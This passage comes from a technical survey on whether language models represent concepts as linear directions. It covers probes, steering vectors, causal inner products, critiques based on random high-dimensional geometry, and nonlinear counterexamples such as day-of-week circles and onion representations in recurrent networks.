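Jiang and colleagues argue that linear structure is a by-product of learning probabilities and doesn't depend on a particular architecture. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues instead that the transformer architecture makes it necessary. Transformers pass information through linear maps, including the unembedding and the part of attention that copies information from one position to another. The paper concludes that any feature read through such a map must lie in a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that is the same in every context.

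To prove this, let w be the vector used to read the feature, so that the reading from an activation h is w · h. If two contexts have the same value of the feature, their readings are equal, so the difference between their activations is at right angles to w. Every activation is the sum of a part along w and a part at right angles to it, and only the part along w affects the reading. All the information the linear map extracts about the feature therefore lies along w, which is the same for all contexts.

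(The published proof calls the split unique without requiring the first part to lie along w. Without that requirement it isn't unique. If w is (1, 0), the activation (4, 2) splits into (4, 0) + (0, 2), but also into (4, 1) + (0, 1), and the first part gives the reading 4 both times.)

The theorem applies to "communicable" features, which Saurez and colleagues define as features that occur in more than one context and that some linear map can recover. It therefore assumes that these features can be recovered linearly. From the premise that one fixed vector recovers a feature in every context, it concludes that what the vector recovers lies along one fixed line, which adds little. Researchers could not have used the theorem to predict that "mine or yours" would be linear in Othello and "black or white" would not, because they would first have had to find out which of the two was communicable.

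The definition also excludes some features that most researchers would call linear, because it requires the reading to be exactly the same in every context where the feature has the same value. In the earlier example, the French sentences had the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the English ones had (1, 1) and (1, 3). The two French readings are equal only if the first weight is zero, and the two English readings only if the second is zero. With both weights at zero, French and English sentences get the same reading, so "French" is not communicable, even though a linear probe separates the two languages perfectly.

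So the explanation would have to depend on the claim that a transformer can only use linearly readable features, which is false for most of the network. An MLP has a nonlinear step, so it can use a feature that no weighted sum recovers. In the Othello example, m was +1 for the player's own disc, p was +1 when Black was to move, and a disc was black when m and p were equal. An MLP can compute m + p and −m − p, replace negative totals with zero, and add the results. The sum is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to the claim for attention, where the choice of which positions to read from is nonlinear.

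They have another, potentially stronger argument, about capacity. A typical model has about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, so the tokens can't all have rows at right angles to one another. They argue that the best solution is to build the rows from a smaller set of shared feature directions, which would explain why "queen" differs from "king" as "woman" differs from "man". But they compare this solution only with giving each token a completely separate direction. Rows could also be nearly at right angles without sharing any features. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and far more than 50,000 nearly perpendicular directions can fit. To show that shared features are best, they would have to explain why shared features predict text better than this arrangement, and that explanation would again have to come from the training objective.

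### Division modulo 97

Saurez and colleagues tested their view by removing the linear output. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. Earlier work found that transformers trained on this kind of arithmetic often arrange the numbers in a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that adding a number corresponds to rotating around the circle.

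The model had a small nonlinear network as its output head instead of the usual linear unembedding. It reached about 95% accuracy on problems it had not trained on. A linear probe fitted to the activations just before the head reached only about 20%, though this was still well above the 1% or so expected from guessing, and the numbers did not form a circle. The outcome depended on the random starting weights. In some runs the circle formed, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded.

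The experiment is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without linear structure at the point where the probe was fitted. It is weaker evidence that a linear output causes the linear structure in ordinary models. With a linear head, the probe result would have been guaranteed, because the head is itself a linear probe, so a model with 95% accuracy would already contain a probe with 95% accuracy.

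The result also doesn't refute Jiang and colleagues. Their argument assumes that the probabilities are a softmax of products between the activation and each token's row, and the nonlinear head breaks that assumption. The activations that Saurez and colleagues probed pass through nonlinear steps before they become scores, so they are more like the activations in a middle layer.

### Frequent pairs and rare pairs

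Neither theory predicts which concepts in a given model will be linear. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the answer in the training text. They studied facts with a subject and an object, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet, across 24 relations. For each relation they asked whether a single linear map could lead from the subject's activation in a middle layer to the last activation, from which the model predicts the object:

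$$h_{\text{object}} \approx W\,h_{\text{subject}} + b$$

They estimated the matrix W and the vector b from eight examples by measuring how small changes in the subject's activation affect the last activation. This is a looser kind of linearity than a shared direction, because W can shift the activations for Miles Davis and Cat Stevens in different directions, while adding one fixed vector would shift every musician's activation identically.

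They tested the map by using it to calculate an edit to the subject's activation that should make the model give a different answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of edits that succeed is the relation's causality score. In the OLMo models, whose training text is public, this score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times the relation's subjects and objects occurred together in that text. The correlation was 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone.

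Scores averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in training for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training at which this happened made little difference. Relations whose pairs were already frequent enough at an early checkpoint usually had good linear maps by then.

By contrast, the relation between a star and its constellation had a causality score of 44%, although OLMo-7B got 84% of the pairs right when the prompt included five examples. On average, a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times in the whole training text. The model had learned the facts without a linear map that works across the relation, and how it recalls them is an open question.

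Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linearity, because testing this would mean retraining models on altered text, which is very expensive. Models also know frequent facts better, and in the final model the causality score and the accuracy differed by only 11 percentage points on average, so it is hard to separate the effect of frequency on linearity from its effect on knowledge in general. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation fell to 0.42. This may be partly because the researchers' counts missed some relevant text, since a text can teach a model what a historian does without using the exact phrase they searched for.

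The quality of the linear maps can also be used to estimate, roughly, how often an object's name occurs in the training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor to do this on OLMo-7B, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's accuracy and its probabilities for the answers. Individual estimates were erratic. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

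Before recording any activations, a researcher could use these thresholds and a count from the training text to predict that OLMo-7B probably has a linear map from countries to their largest cities. The count wouldn't give them W, however, and a new model would need its own threshold.

### Proofs about the last layer, evidence from the middle

The softmax formula contains only the last layer's activation. Lee, Canby and colleagues stress that the theorems of Jiang and colleagues, and the related theory of which inner product to use, therefore apply only to that layer. Yet researchers usually get their best results from earlier layers. In the studies the survey collects, probes and steering vectors for sentiment and political perspective work best in the middle of the network and get worse towards the end. Probes for dates and places stop improving about halfway through. Researchers have found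 clearly nonlinear representations most often in the last layer.

Newer models show the same pattern on other tasks. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) fitted probes throughout Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models for a multilingual set of text tasks. In every model, probes on intermediate layers outperformed those on the final layer. Probes usually worked best on the output of a normalisation step inside a layer rather than on the residual stream.

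But not every study finds a middle peak. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used linear probes to predict how many more tokens Qwen3-4B would write when answering mathematics problems. Their error fell mostly across the middle third of the network, then stayed level. An earlier study of output length had found that layers 8 to 15 were the most informative, and *How Much is Left?* concludes that the best layer depends on the set-up.

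The mismatch may arise partly because the theory and the experiments concern different features. The softmax argument covers concepts that distinguish one possible next token from another. After "The capital of France is", the last activation has to make "Paris" likely, but it has much less need to represent whether the whole text is cheerful or true. A model could discard that information in its final layers without contradicting any of the theorems. This would fit the decline for sentiment, though it can't explain why middle layers represent sentiment linearly.

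One possible reason to steer before the last layer is that a vector added to the last activation changes each token's score in the softmax by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. A vector for French would raise the score of "le" just as much where the sentence needs a verb as where it needs an article. If we add the vector in a middle layer, the remaining layers can adapt its effect to the sentence.

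The division experiment makes the success of linear probes in middle layers more puzzling. It showed that activations need not be linear when a nonlinear stage follows, and in a transformer nonlinear stages follow every layer except the last. On that reasoning, linear structure should be most likely in the last layer. One suggestion from 2023 is that networks tend to represent information in forms that take little computation to retrieve. A later component can read a direction with one weighted sum, whereas reading "black or white" in the Othello example took two sums and a nonlinear step. Lee, Canby and colleagues regard this suggestion as largely speculative.

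Linear structure in intermediate layers is possible for at least some tasks. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that some transformers can parse sentences from a certain class of artificial grammars while their intermediate layers keep the grammatical categories linearly separable for any given sentence structure. The proof constructs the weights by hand, and the paper does not explain how ordinary training would produce this structure.

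## Do distances and angles carry meaning?

Most of the claims so far need very little geometry, because probing, steering and comparing differences between words use only sums and multiples of vectors. But researchers also compare directions by their cosine and project activations onto directions, which requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. They nearly always use the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, but this choice is only a convention.

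### The same vectors with a different cosine

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.71. If we stretch the second axis by a factor of three, they become (1, 0) and (1, 3), and the cosine falls to 0.32. A probe with weights (2, 3) gives 2 and 5 on the original vectors. If we divide its second weight by three to compensate for the stretch, the new probe, (2, 1), gives the same readings on the stretched vectors. A researcher using only probes and sums could not tell the two versions apart, but one using cosines would find the vectors much less similar after the stretch.

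We could recover the old cosine by changing the rule as well. An inner product has the general form

$$\langle u, v\rangle = u^\top M v$$

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. For the ordinary rule, M has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If we replace the second one with 1/9, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.71 again. So a cosine depends on M as much as on the two vectors.

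One might hope that training picks out the right M. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that it can't do so for the last activation and the unembedding. Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector b. If we change every token's row from u to Au + b and every last activation from h to $A^{-\top}h$, then

$$(A^{-\top}h)\cdot(Au_y + b) = h\cdot u_y + c$$

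where c is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. For example, the activation (2, 1) gives the row (0, 1) a score of 1. If we triple the second entry of the row and divide the activation's second entry by three, the score is (2, 1/3) · (0, 3), which is still 1. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it can't favour one version over the other, although their cosines differ.

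### Choosing the inner product by what words mean

Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product by a requirement about meaning: concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles.

They define a concept by counterfactual word pairs, which differ in only one respect. For gender, these include "man"/"woman" and "king"/"queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. Separability doesn't depend on how often each combination occurs, so gender and language would still be separable if most French texts were about men.

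Suppose the vocabulary consists of just those four words, with the following rows in the unembedding:

| Word | Row | Change in score after adding (1, 0) | Change in score after adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| reine | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The row difference is consistently (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. The softmax formula implies that each is an exact probe for its own concept. But the gender probe makes a poor steering vector. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises "queen" relative to "king", but it also raises "roi" relative to "king", which makes French output more likely. Adding (1, −1) raises both feminine words equally relative to the masculine ones and doesn't change the odds between a French word and its English equivalent.

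Each concept has two vectors. Its row difference is used to read the concept, and its steering vector is used to change it. In general, a good steering vector has a positive product with the concept's row difference and a product of zero with the row difference of every concept separable from it. Park and colleagues prove that the difference between two activations has this property if the prompts differ only in the concept, as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," are meant to.

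A causal inner product is any inner product that puts all causally separable concepts at right angles. For the four words, one such inner product has

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and we can check that (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an inner product of zero. Multiplying by M also turns each probe into the matching steering vector: it sends (1, 0) to (1, −1), and (1, 1) to (0, 1), which changes the language without changing the gender. Park and colleagues prove that every causal inner product does this, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

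Finding M this way in a real model would take thousands of concepts. They avoid this by assuming that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about its gender, and likewise for any two separable concepts. The inverse of the rows' covariance matrix, which records how the rows spread out and in which directions, then gives a suitable M:

$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}$$

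In the example, the covariance of the four rows is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u) = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its inverse is exactly four times the M above. One can get the same result by rescaling the space until the rows spread equally in all directions, a step known as whitening, and then using ordinary cosines. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses this form to compare concepts across languages.

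In a space of d dimensions, the requirement leaves d numbers free, in effect one scale for each of d separable concepts. Park and colleagues set them all equal and acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice. The relative lengths of concepts are therefore still a convention.

### The tests on Llama-2

Park and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, whose unembedding has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts, mostly from the BATS analogy test, including plurals, verb endings, translations and the difference between common and rare synonyms. The lists had between 4 and 63 pairs, since both words had to be single tokens. ("Princess" takes two tokens, so it has no row of its own.)

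To test whether a concept had a direction, they left out one word pair at a time, averaged the differences for the remaining pairs, and measured how closely the omitted pair's difference aligned with that average. The omitted pairs aligned much better than 100,000 random word pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

Most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to one another under the causal inner product. The exceptions generally made sense. The verb concepts overlapped with each other, and so did the translations. Capitalisation overlapped with every translation except French to Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals, while German capitalises all nouns.

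To steer the model, they multiplied the gender direction by the inverse covariance and added the result to the last activation for prompts that call for "king". After "Long live the", "queen" rose from the fourth most likely word to the first, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five. The log-odds between "King" and "king" did not change. By the softmax formula, the change in those log-odds equals the strength times the causal inner product of the gender direction with the difference between "King" and "king". If the two are perpendicular, the log-odds can't change, so the lack of change is not independent evidence for the inner product.

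These steering vectors are unusual because researchers can calculate them from the unembedding and a list of word pairs before running any prompts. But the method only works for the last activation, and only for concepts that have word pairs. Lee, Canby and colleagues note that it does not naturally extend to a feature like the Golden Gate Bridge.

The ordinary inner product also worked fairly well in Llama-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under it too, although the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product failed to capture the meanings, but the causal one still worked. Jiang and colleagues offer a reason why ordinary angles might work even though the training objective doesn't require it. In their theory, a concept's steering vector often lines up with its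 row difference. Since the steering vector must have a small inner product with the row differences of unrelated concepts, the row differences of unrelated concepts end up nearly perpendicular to each other. The Gemma-2B result suggests that we can't rely on ordinary angles in every model.

### Made-up concepts are nearly perpendicular too

Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 1/64 for Llama-2's 4,096 dimensions. The post *the geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language* used this to question the results, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, developed the objection.

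In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues extended the method to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "animal". They predicted that the vector for "animal" would be perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal", and found this in Gemma-2B. Golechha and colleagues, whose main target was this paper, ran the same code on nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", and got much the same result. They got it again with a random, untrained unembedding. They also found that words for joy were spread around zero on the axis for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative values.

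High dimension is only part of their explanation. Whitening pushes the rows towards being perpendicular, and if there are no more tokens than dimensions it can make them exactly so. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates this with a vocabulary of six letters. After whitening, each letter has an axis to itself. Let us declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is also a "lant". The vector for "blegg" is the average of its members, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), and the vector for "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Then

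$$\text{blegg}\cdot(\text{lant} - \text{blegg}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

so an invented hierarchy passes the test for "animal" and "mammal". Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so the relation would hold only approximately, but that is also all that anyone observed.

One of the researchers behind the original work replied in the comments on the post that the plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimate of the direction for joy. When he estimated both directions, their cosine was 0.22. This is about ten times the typical value for random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so the two directions are not random with respect to each other, but the positive sign means they are not opposite either. The original researchers also argued by email that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two need not point in opposite directions. Golechha and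 colleagues remained concerned about what this would mean for steering.

The reply also reported new baselines, some much more informative than others. When the researchers replaced each parent category with a random one, the perpendicular relation disappeared. Lee, Canby and colleagues consider this trivial, and the arithmetic supports them. If a child and a random parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child is −0.71 rather than 0, whatever the words mean. When the researchers shuffled the rows among the words, the perpendicular relation remained, which confirms that category membership alone can produce it.

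The most informative baseline estimated the parent and the child from different words. In the six-letter example, leaving a out of the average turns "blegg" into (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0). Its product with the step to "lant" is then −1/2, so the two are not perpendicular. The shuffled rows also failed to give perpendicular vectors, but the trained rows still gave nearly perpendicular ones. So the other animals' rows carry information about where a new mammal will be, which neither high dimension nor shared membership explains. However, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found the same pattern in word vectors derived only from how often words appear near each other in text, so the pattern doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

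The objection greatly weakens the evidence from the near-zero cosines between the 27 concepts in Llama-2, since unrelated directions would produce them anyway. It doesn't affect the test with omitted pairs, which already compared real pairs with random ones. The overlaps between concepts are harder to judge, because some would appear even with random rows if the word lists share words. For example, if "add", "adds" and "adding" had perpendicular rows of equal length, the steps from "add" to "adds" and from "add" to "adding" would have a cosine of 0.5. The word lists also help to explain the overlap between capitalisation and translation, since translating "ami" as "Freund" changes a small letter to a capital.

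### An inner product for each prompt

The three researchers who proposed the causal inner product now argue for a geometry that changes with the prompt. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between two activations by how much the resulting probabilities differ.

In the four-word vocabulary, adding (0, 1) to the activation raises the scores of "roi" and "reine" by 1. After an English prompt that makes "king" and "queen" almost certain, this hardly changes the probabilities, so the step is very short. After a prompt that makes "king" and "roi" equally likely, it makes "roi" 2.7 times as likely as "king", so the step is long. No single inner product can give both lengths, because it assigns (0, 1) the same length after every prompt.

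This leads to a method they call dual steering. If β is a probe and ε a small number, each step Δh solves

$$\mathrm{Cov}[u \mid h]\,\Delta h = \varepsilon\,\beta$$

The covariance is again that of the unembedding rows, but with each row now weighted by its token's current probability. They prove that the path of such steps reaches a given probe reading with the smallest possible change in the output probabilities.

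They also criticise their earlier steering test. "King" and "king" compete with every other token, so both probabilities can change a great deal while the log-odds between them stay fixed. In Gemma-3-4B, they tried to turn verbs into the third person after a text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe directly moved some of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Dual steering also disturbed unrelated outputs less across the other concepts they tested, although ordinary addition sometimes did nearly as well when the vector they added was a difference between average activations.

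The method can fail when a confident model gives almost all the probability to a few words. If only "father" and "uncle" are likely, their rows don't spread in the direction from "father" to "mother", and the equation for that step has no solution. Park, Nief and colleagues add a small constant to the covariance to avoid this. They have worked out the method only for the softmax layer and leave the intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, for future work.

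### A probe and a steering vector are different objects

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, September 2026) calls using a probe as a steering vector a "type mismatch" and builds a general argument on this point. A steering vector is a displacement in activation space, while a probe is a function that takes an activation and returns a number. They are easy to confuse because software stores both as lists of the same length.

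Steering vectors and probes change differently when the axes are rescaled. Suppose a steering vector and a probe both have the entries (1, 1). If we stretch the second axis by three, the steering vector becomes (1, 3), because it has to connect the same two activations as before. The probe becomes (1, 1/3), because it has to give the same readings. Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6, although both still do what they did before.

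Yao and colleagues prove that, with two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into nonzero steering vectors agrees with every such change of axes. One also has to choose an inner product. The causal inner product is one option, and adding a probe's weights directly to an activation amounts to choosing the ordinary one. This may partly explain why trained probes steered so much worse than difference-in-means in AxBench, since difference-in-means already gives a displacement and needs no conversion.

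Some changes of axes have no effect on what a network computes. Yao and colleagues argue that if such a change alters a quantity, that quantity is a property of the particular weights and not of the model. Attention is an example. In each attention head, one matrix turns the residual stream at a position into a query, and another turns it into a key. The product of a query and a key determines how much the head copies from the key's position to the query's.

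If two keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the query is (2, 3), the keys' dot products with the query are 2 and 5. Suppose we triple the weights that produce the second entry of every key and divide the weights that produce the second entry of every query by three. The keys become (1, 0) and (1, 3) and the query becomes (2, 1), so the dot products are still 2 and 5. The network gives the same output for every text, but the cosine between the keys falls from 0.71 to 0.32, so the cosine is not a property of what the network computes.

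Many models restrict this freedom by rotating pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. We can no longer stretch one coordinate of a pair alone, but we can still scale whole pairs by different factors, which can change both cosines and lengths.

This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys based on their cosines with one another. It could delete different tokens in two networks with identical outputs. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice, but they object to explaining its success by angles that a rewrite can change. They suggest measuring how much the products with actual queries would change if one key replaced another. In the example, this change is 3 both before and after the rewrite.

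Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles are facts about that network. But they argue that anyone drawing a more general conclusion from the angles must show that they are stable across training runs, which researchers rarely do.

### Which angles survive in the residual stream

Rewriting the queries and keys does not touch the residual stream, so it rules out no claim about angles there. The stream allows rewrites of its own, but they are gentler. Rotating it preserves every angle. If normalisation divides each activation by its overall size, we can also double everything that the layers write to the stream, which changes lengths but not angles. We can't stretch a single axis, because this would change the overall size by different factors for different activations, and the normalised results would no longer match. (Where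 normalisation also subtracts the average, one should remove the direction in which all coordinates are equal before measuring angles, because later layers never receive it.)

These rewrites therefore preserve the cosine between two steering vectors at the same layer, and the cosine between a probe and a steering vector. But doubling the stream doubles every displacement and halves every probe's weights, so if we use a probe's weights as a steering vector, the size of the displacement it adds is arbitrary.

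An angle that survives doesn't necessarily reflect similar meanings. For example, the AxBench directions within a genre were close together largely because they shared comparison texts.

The last activation, after the final normalisation, can be changed in more ways than the stream without affecting the model's outputs. Some models multiply each coordinate by its own factor at that point. If the unembedding doesn't share its table with the embedding, we can divide one factor by three and triple the matching entries in the unembedding to compensate. This changes the ordinary cosines between unembedding rows but not the causal ones, because the covariance changes along with the rows. In the four-word vocabulary, gender and language stay exactly perpendicular under the causal inner product, while their ordinary cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.32. But causal cosines would be just as stable if the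 unembedding were filled with random numbers, so their stability isn't evidence that the angle reflects anything the model learned.

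## Where does one direction per concept fail?

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, that all features are directions, and a weak form, that some are. A single exception refutes the strong form, but no number of exceptions can refute the weak one. Supporting cases don't prove the strong form either. Lee, Canby and colleagues point out that researchers used "gender" for the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and for bias in sentences about nurses in another, and that finding a direction for one doesn't guarantee a direction for the other. New models also keep replacing the ones researchers have tested.

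Under the strong form, weighted sums of coordinates are enough to read every feature, and each feature needs only one sum. The days of the week show that one sum isn't always enough, and a small network that memorises sequences shows that weighted sums can fail altogether.

### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) groups similar vectors from sparse autoencoders and examines the shape of each group. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, and so do the months.

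The four seasons are a simpler example. Suppose winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The steps from each season to the next are (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). Each step means "one season later", but the steps point in four different directions and their average is zero, so difference-in-means would find no direction for that meaning.

The circle is still linear in a broader sense. It lies in a plane, and we can read the season from two weighted sums, one for each coordinate. A single linear map, the quarter turn from (x, y) to (−y, x), takes every season to the next. "Winter" also has a direction, since the first coordinate is 1 for winter and 0 or −1 for the other seasons. So the circle is a counterexample only if we treat "which season" as one feature and require each feature to have one dimension. Engels and colleagues agree that their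 circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

They also call a two-dimensional feature reducible, meaning that it is really two simpler ones, if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that never occur together. The four seasons are reducible because rotating them by 45 degrees puts them at the corners of a square, where knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict the other. Seven days around a circle can't be split into independent coordinates.

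Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of vectors from GPT-2 by how close they were to irreducible. The days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The researchers found few other groups they could interpret, and don't know whether such features are rare or just hard to recognise.

To test whether models use the circles, they asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 and 10, about as many as it would by guessing.

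The next experiment, in Mistral and Llama, moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

This shows that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they do the arithmetic on it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits base ten, rather than every 12. Predicting the method of calculation from the shape of the representation would therefore have given the wrong answer.

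### Numbers on a spiral

Numbers repeat in some respects and grow in others. If we place the number n at

$$\big(n,\ \cos(2\pi n/10),\ \sin(2\pi n/10)\big)$$

we get a spiral that makes one turn every ten numbers. The numbers 7 and 17 are at the same point of the turn, because they share a last digit, but at different heights.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a more general version of this spiral. They propose that the models add numbers by combining their angles, since the angle for a + b is the sum of the angles for a and b. Adding the two activations wouldn't add the angles, because the cosine of a sum is cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and computing those products takes nonlinear steps. Interventions confirmed that the spiral matters a great deal for addition and subtraction,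 and somewhat for multiplication and integer division.

Like the circle, the spiral lies in a subspace that linear probes can read. A probe for a number's size would find a valid direction, the height of the spiral, but would miss the last digit.

### Position stored as size

A more serious counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single activation at each step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs, a common type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them in order. After the last token is read, that single activation has to hold the whole sequence.

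In the largest networks, each position in the sequence had its own subspace, as the researchers had expected. The smallest networks used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred, and stored its position as the size of the vector.

Suppose there are two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the network stores the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of it. There are four possible sequences of length two:

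| Sequence | Activation |
|---|---|
| a, a | (1.1, 0) |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) |
| b, b | (0, 1.1) |

The larger coordinate gives the first token. If we subtract that token, the remainder gives the second. The trained networks work similarly. They output the first token, receive it as their next input, and remove it from the activation. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because the network peels off one layer at a time.

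No linear probe can recover the second token. The four activations lie on a straight line in the order of the table, and the second token alternates a, b, a, b along that line. A linear probe applies one threshold to a weighted sum, so it can divide the line at only one point, but separating the a's from the b's takes three.

Steering still works, because adding (0.1, −0.1) changes the second token from b to a, whatever the first one is. This is nearly the reverse of the circle, where probes can read the season but the step to the next one has no fixed direction. Unusually, the length of the added vector also determines which token changes. Adding (1, −1), which points the same way, changes the first token instead of changing the second one more strongly.

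To test this account, Csordás and colleagues edited the activation in ways that should make the network repeat an altered sequence. They tried three kinds of edit: replacing a subspace for each position, replacing a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and adding a vector whose scale depends on the position.

| Numbers in the activation | Sequences repeated correctly | Edit by position subspace | Edit by pair subspace | Edit by scale |
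|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The edit by scale works at every network size, even in networks that clearly have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses scale to store position. The case that the small networks do so rests on the failure of the other two edits. Probes, including a nonlinear one, also failed to read the whole sequence at once from the 64-number network.

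This refutes the strong hypothesis more thoroughly than the circles do, but only for a tiny network on an artificial task. The method also suits only information that the network will use in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues think the small networks use this method because 30 tokens and nine positions form far more combinations than the 64 dimensions available to store them. Language models also track many more features than their activations have dimensions, but Csordás and colleagues didn't test whether transformers store anything this way.

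### Steering along a curve

Goodfire lists many other curved representations, including historical years in language models, colours in image models and the tree of life in a model of genomes. If a concept lies along a curve, steering in a straight line leaves the curve. For example, if the seasons lie on a circle with winter at (1, 0) and summer at (−1, 0), the straight path between them passes through (0, 0), which is equally far from all four seasons, whereas the path around the circle passes through spring.

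Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they replaced the activation with each of 50 points in turn between two answers, along either the curve or the straight line.

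The probability moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any single day.

They also fitted a curve through the model's output probabilities and asked which distances between activations best predict distances along it. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the distances are exactly proportional, apart from a constant.)

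| Concept | Correlation for distance along the activation curve | Correlation for straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

When activations represent ages, the straight-line distance between two of them poorly predicts how differently the model behaves. This is another problem for cosines and other measures that compare activations directly, whichever inner product is used.

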